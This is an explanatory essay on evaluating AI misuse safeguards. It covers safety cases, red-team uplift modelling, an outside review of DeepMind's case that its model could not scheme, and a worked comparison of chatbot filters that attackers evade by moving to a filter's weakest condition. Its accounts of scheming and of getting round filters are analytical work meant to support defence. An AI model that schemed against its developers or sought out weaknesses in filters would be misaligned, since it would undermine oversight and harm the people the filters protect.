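HSE has no formula for when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, but its nuclear inspectors start from rules of thumb. They expect companies to spend up to three times the benefit to reduce risks to workers, twice the benefit for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public. By the rule for workers, the company would have to fit the guard. If the guard prevented only one death every ten years, the cost would be five times the benefit and the company could probably refuse. HSE therefore expects companies to vary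 their assumptions and see whether the answer changes. It doesn't accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument for a decision.

Assessors should subtract a control's side effects from its benefits before applying any of these factors. Suppose a control prevents 10 injuries a year and causes 20 equally serious ones. If an assessor counted the 20 injuries as a cost, the cost would be only twice the benefit, so the control would be compulsory under a factor of three even though it causes more harm than it prevents.

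HSE inspectors usually don't need this arithmetic because they can compare a company's controls with recognised good practice. A new technology may have no recognised good practice, as is the case for many AI safeguards, so the company has to weigh the risk against the sacrifice directly. An overcautious chatbot filter also places much of the sacrifice on the users it blocks, whereas an employer usually pays for a machine guard.

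### What goes into a safety case

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has a claim, an argument for the claim, and evidence for each step. The fuel tank from the section on testing over time can serve as an example.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The tank will overflow less than once in 1,000 years |
| Argument | The switch has to prevent an overflow once in ten years and fails about once in 114 demands, so the tank should overflow about once in 1,140 years |
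| Evidence | Filling records, failure records from similar switches, and yearly tests |
| Possible defeater | A test can leave the switch disabled |

A defeater is a doubt that would undermine the argument if justified. The company can answer the doubt about the lever by fitting a pin that stops it from going too low. In other cases, it might collect more evidence or make a narrower claim. If a doubt remains, the company should estimate how much risk it adds and have someone with authority accept that risk. A safety case is unfinished if it lists a serious doubt that the company hasn't handled in any of these ways.

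### The UK institute's five steps

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* proposes a five-step process for evaluating safeguards against misuse. It recommends that developers first state what the safeguards must achieve and against which attackers. For example, if a developer's rules forbid users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model, the developer can require that the safeguards prevent this use.

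Developers then list their safeguards, including those that keep the others working over time. Next, they collect evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, such as the results of expert attacks and tests on fixed sets of requests. Outsiders should either gather some of this evidence or check it. Fourth, developers plan regular reassessments, because people will find new attacks. Finally, they decide whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to do so. The institute also sees value in showing this justification to outside reviewers and publishing a version with sensitive details removed.

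The five steps cover whether protection works and lasts, but not whether legitimate users can still do their work or whether the safeguards cause harm. A model that refused every request could pass. A developer could correct this in the first step by adding requirements such as "the safeguards wrongly block no more than 1 per cent of requests from any major group of users".

### From attack tests to a risk estimate

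A test result such as "experts needed seven hours" doesn't show whether the risk is acceptable. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to estimate harm from such results. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this method as one of several options.

The example is about an invented company whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Experts write a set of harmful requests to represent what the novice would need to ask. The company pays a red team to attack its safeguards by trying to get useful answers to these requests, and records how many each attacker gets answered and how long it takes. Banning the attackers' accounts would interrupt the test, so a separate team estimates how long a ban would have delayed them, and the company adds that to the recorded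 time.

The company then puts these times into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. For any version of the assistant, the expected harm per year is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the harm from a successful attempt, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. Safeguards affect p(t) by slowing people down. If it takes two months to get past the safeguards for every month of useful work, somebody needs three months to make one month's progress.

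Suppose there are 20 attempts a year. The percentages in the last three columns are chances of success.

| Time the person will spend | Share of attempts | No assistant | Assistant without safeguards | Assistant with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 5% | 1.2% |
| **Expected successes per year** | | **0.016** | **0.28** | **0.054** |

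The safeguards reduce the number of successful attacks the assistant adds from 0.264 a year (about one every four years) to 0.038 a year (about one every 26 years). That is good enough if the company's limit is one extra attack in 20 years. But with 27 attempts a year instead of 20, the added attacks would exceed that limit, and nobody knows the number of attempts that precisely.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and say that some are false but that a company can make all of them cautious:

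- an attempt takes at least two weeks to succeed;
- the number of attempts per year is fixed;
- attempts are independent of one another;
- the assistant affects the risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes;
- people make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards;
- people need only a fixed number of answers a day.

Independence is probably the hardest to defend, because one person can publish a method that helps everyone else. The company therefore keeps testing after release and commits to correcting the problem within a month if the estimated risk is heading above the limit. In a simulation with example figures, the risk took three months to reach the limit after someone found a way past all the safeguards, so a month was fast enough. A month would be far too slow for an attack that takes only days, which Clymer and colleagues leave for future work.

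The case also depends on the red team being more skilled than the people it represents, novices with less than $30,000. A good result is therefore little evidence of how the control would perform against a well-funded group. For many of the other claims, such as that the requests are representative, the only evidence listed is expert judgement.

Like the five principles, the example covers protection under attack and over time, but not lost function or side effects. Its safeguards include banning accounts and reporting the worst cases to the police after human review. A company that used these safeguards would also need to estimate how many legitimate researchers it would ban or report by mistake.

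### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that to cause such harm, a model would need to be able to act as stealthily as the most skilled humans and to understand its own situation. Its tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

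*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) compares the safety case with what safety engineers expect in other industries. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually clear argument but found large gaps.

| What was missing | Why it matters |
|---|---|
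| A definition of the system | The model may be more dangerous with tools and long-term memory than alone |
| A description of where the model would work | "Internal deployment" could mean DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees |
| A risk target | Without a definition of "severe harm" or a limit on its probability, nobody can say how much evidence is enough |
| An estimate of residual risk | DeepMind listed doubts about its argument but did not explain why the remaining risk was acceptable |
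| A plan for upkeep | The case covered "immediate successors" within four months, with no measurable conditions for when it would stop applying |

The lack of upkeep is a particular problem because developers want their models to understand their own situation better, which makes them more useful. DeepMind's own progress could therefore invalidate the argument.

The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. They cited the CrowdStrike outage and the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after faulty software sent over four million orders in 45 minutes. In both cases, one bad change got past ordinary checks without anyone hiding it. CrowdStrike is the stronger example because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm. Neither accident shows that an AI system could cause such damage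 on purpose, but both weaken the claim that ordinary oversight is enough to prevent it.

Barrett and colleagues judged the document as if DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had. If the document was only a research exercise, some of the gaps matter less.

### How AI developers judge their own safeguards

AI developers' policies mostly describe the required standard in words. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company evaluates how likely severe harm is with its safeguards in place. Before release, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide.

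In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). It also began rewriting the framework. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to computing costs (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). On 1 September, the company classified a model as Critical for the first time, because of the model's hacking abilities (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

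Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophes significantly more likely. Anthropic keeps this industry-wide recommendation separate from its own plans because it won't commit to following it if competitors don't. It also publishes Risk Reports on whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, which is close to the comparison in clause 8 of ISO 14971. These reports cover both overall risk and the risk that Anthropic's models add, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s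 RSP v3.0*.

Outside assessors have given such policies low marks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The scores cover only written policies, so the companies' practice could be better or worse, and some policies have changed since.

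Vague wording also makes a company's commitments harder to enforce. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for breaking their own published frameworks, but it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to minimise risk "sufficiently". Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated limit still accepts some level of risk through the safeguards it chooses. A written limit lets outsiders see that level and notice if the company later raises it.

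### Choosing between two filters

Suppose a company has to choose between two filters for the chatbot in the earlier base-rate example, which receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught on average | 95% | 90% |
| Harmful requests caught in its worst condition | 70% | 85% |
| Legitimate requests blocked per day | 50,000 | 5,000 |

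On average, filter A misses 5 harmful requests a day and filter B misses 10. A therefore stops 5 more a day but blocks 45,000 more legitimate requests, or 9,000 for each additional harmful request it stops. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, A is better only if stopping one harmful request is worth more than avoiding 9,000 false blocks. With the highest British factor, ten, the company could choose B only if stopping one harmful request were worth less than avoiding 900 false blocks.

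This comparison changes if attackers look for weaknesses. Suppose some people sending harmful requests switch to the condition where the filter performs worst, such as a particular language, while the others carry on as before.

| Share who move | A misses per day | B misses per day | Extra false blocks for each additional harmful request A stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 | 9,000 |
| 10% | 7.5 | 10.5 | 15,000 |
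| 20% | 10 | 11 | 45,000 |
| 25% | 11.25 | 11.25 | A stops no more than B |
| All | 30 | 15 | A stops fewer than B |

If more than a quarter of them move, B is better at both stopping misuse and letting legitimate users work. Filter A makes sense when each harmful request could do a lot of damage and the people sending these requests won't search for a way around the filter, for example because they act on impulse. For the worst dangers, such as biological weapons, B may well be the safer choice even though A has the higher average, because somebody trying to build a weapon is especially likely to look for a weak spot in the filter.

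The company should check the worst-condition figures before relying on them. If testers try 50 conditions, the lowest score will partly reflect bad luck, so they should repeat the test in that condition with new requests. If A is weak in only one language, the company could use B for that language and A for the others.

Suppose the company prefers B because it expects attackers to adapt, but then discovers that B blocks 20 people a day who urgently need to know what to do about a poisoning. Their questions resemble requests for poisons. Filter A makes far more mistakes but lets these questions through. If one in 100 of these blocks leads to a serious injury, B causes 73 serious injuries a year. If one in 1,000 missed harmful requests also leads to a serious injury, and all the attackers have moved to the worst condition, the totals are as follows.

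| Serious injuries per year | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| From harmful requests it misses | 11 | 5 |
| From emergency questions it blocks | 0 | 73 |
| Total | 11 | 78 |

The emergency questions make up only 0.4 per cent of B's false blocks, but they are enough to make B the worse choice. If the company sent such questions to a separate system that gives only first-aid advice, B would probably be the better choice again. The company would then have to repeat the attack tests, because some attackers would start describing their requests as emergencies.

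### Who should judge

The developer knows its system best and can run tests that outsiders can't. Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer sets the criteria for acceptable risk and reviews its own work before release. But people who have spent months building a safeguard tend to notice evidence that it works, and a delay costs their company money. Trying to show that a system is not safe to deploy, as Barrett and colleagues did with DeepMind's system, helps to counter this bias.

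Anthropic itself thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate. The amount of work seems manageable, since one round of the DeepMind review took about four person-months. Delay may be a bigger obstacle, because companies want to release models quickly and several rounds could take much longer.

Outside judges matter most where a company doesn't bear the harm. A company that blocks too many requests loses customers, so it has some reason to fix this, at least for large groups of users. It has less reason to protect strangers from misuse or small groups from side effects. But reviewers who look only at misuse have little reason to object to an overcautious filter, so the people who decide should hear from users whose requests are blocked as well as from security experts.

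### Are the risk estimates good enough?

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs, but think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. If a company writes down a figure such as 20 attempts a year, other people can challenge it, and the company can check how the model's estimate would change if the figure were 200.

There are also good reasons to doubt these estimates. Successful attacks of this kind are so rare that there is little experience to check them against. Barrett and colleagues considered putting numbers on the strength of DeepMind's evidence but published only verbal ratings, because the numbers would have been highly subjective. Cautious assumptions only partly solve the problem. If a company chooses a cautious value for every input, the model may show unacceptable risk for nearly any product, and Clymer and colleagues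 warn that such estimates risk "crying wolf".

The estimates are more reliable for comparing two safeguards than for showing that one is safe enough. If more than a quarter of attackers move to the worst condition, filter B is better regardless of how many harmful requests there are or how much damage each one does, as long as filter B has no serious side effects. But if few attackers move, the choice depends on figures that nobody knows well. For example, if there were 100 harmful requests a day, filter A would block 9,000 extra legitimate requests for each additional harmful one it stopped, but if there were 1,000, it would block only 900.

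An absolute limit, such as one extra attack in 20 years, works only if all of these figures are roughly right. When nobody can estimate the probability of harm, ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to list the possible consequences and to have separate criteria for accepting such risks. An AI company could give only vetted users access to any ability that could kill thousands of people if misused, until outside experts have failed to get past the safeguards in a test of agreed length. The company could follow that rule without knowing how many people will try to misuse the ability.
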